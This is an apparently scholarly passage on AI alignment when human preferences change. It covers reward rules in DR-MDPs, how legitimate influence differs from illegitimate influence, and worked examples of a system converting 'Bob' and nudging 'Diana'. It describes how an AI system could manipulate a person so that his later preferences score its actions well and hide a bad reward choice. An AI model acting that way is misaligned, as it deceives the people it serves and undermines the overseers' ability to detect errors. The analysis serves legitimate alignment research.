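We can make this idea an evaluation rule by scoring each step with the last θ that the person reached legitimately. The state must then store one extra reward parameter. Suppose we classify Bob's conversion as illegitimate and Diana's nudge as legitimate. R_N scores all of Bob's steps, so over three steps leaving him alone earns 30 points and always influencing him earns −300. Diana's changes count, so always nudging her earns 100 and leaving her alone earns 30. The rule fits both judgements, and it would also use Bob's new θ if he changed his mind by himself. But to apply it, we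 would have to classify every possible change as legitimate or not, and the transition function T gives only the probability of each change.

Some proposals use the person's own approval as the test of legitimacy. Paul and Sunstein, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made him better off. This test accepts Bob's conversion, since influenced Bob is pleased with it. Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge can create the approval that seems to justify it, and he requires approval both before and after. If we apply this stricter condition to the numbers in the table, it rejects both Diana's nudge and Bob's conversion. But Pettigrew applies it to the weighted averages by which people should decide. If tired Diana gives her present self less than 45% of the weight, she approves of the nudge in advance.

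The cause of a change matters even when no system is trying to influence anyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose answers to moral questions shifted over time, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. If someone's later answers reflect more thought, the system should use those. If he gave some answers without considering all the information, the system should rely on the ones he thought about. If his preferences haven't settled, the researchers should show him more cases and wait. The answers alone could look the same in all three situations.

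This approach explains the difference between Bob and Diana better than stable tastes do, and it doesn't need an observer who knows everything. Its weakness is that people disagree about particular ways of changing someone. Advertising, religious upbringing, a moving novel and a persistent friend all change people through more than evidence and arguments. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have discussed preference change and rational choice at length but have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

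### Whether the problem is new

A reader may object that this problem is not specific to changing preferences. Every MDP needs a reward function, and the mathematics never determines which one to use. Facts about the office coffee machine don't establish that a cup is worth 3 points, or that the office should count the coffee drinkers' pleasure and ignore the colleague who hates the smell. Someone chose that reward from outside the model, so we should expect Bob's model to need an outside value judgement too.

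The objection is right that, in general, no transition function implies what anyone ought to want. Carroll and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one reward function. The unidentifiability argument would be trivial if it showed only that facts about what happens don't determine what is good.

But the usual way to supply the missing reward is to learn it from the person, and Bob's table assumes that the engineer has already done this perfectly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will do, and from the dynamic problem of a target that changes. Bob's example assumes that the epistemic problem is solved, so the engineer knows what Bob wants in each frame of mind and how every action affects him. That would be enough to start computing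 if Bob had one reward function, but he has two, so she still has no objective.

The deflationary reader can answer that competing objectives aren't new either. Researchers have long studied multi-objective MDPs, in which each run is scored on several scales, such as speed and safety. Someone has to combine these scales into one, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this step also requires a value judgement. The engineer could treat R_N and R_I the same way and score every step by αR_N + (1 − α)R_I. With α fixed in advance, no action could change the weights, so the problem would be an ordinary MDP. As with the mixed ratings, the system would then influence Bob only if R_I had more than about 35% of the weight.

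This answer works for any rule that fixes its standard before the system acts, including initial and privileged reward. But such rules can't give more authority to a view the person reaches later for good reasons, such as a therapy client's better understanding of himself.

Under real-time and final reward, which do respond to the person Bob becomes, the system's actions determine which of his reward functions come to exist, and therefore which ones score the run. This difficulty doesn't arise with speed and safety, because driving fast doesn't make safety stop counting. The comparison with voting is limited in the same way, since a committee that can replace the voters needs a rule about who may vote as well as the fair procedure it would need to combine the votes of a fixed group.

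The difference also affects how people discover a bad choice of reward. If the engineer gives coffee too many points, the people in the office can tell her, and brewing more coffee doesn't normally change their minds about the error. If she chooses final reward and the system converts Bob, he will tell her she chose well even if the choice was bad.
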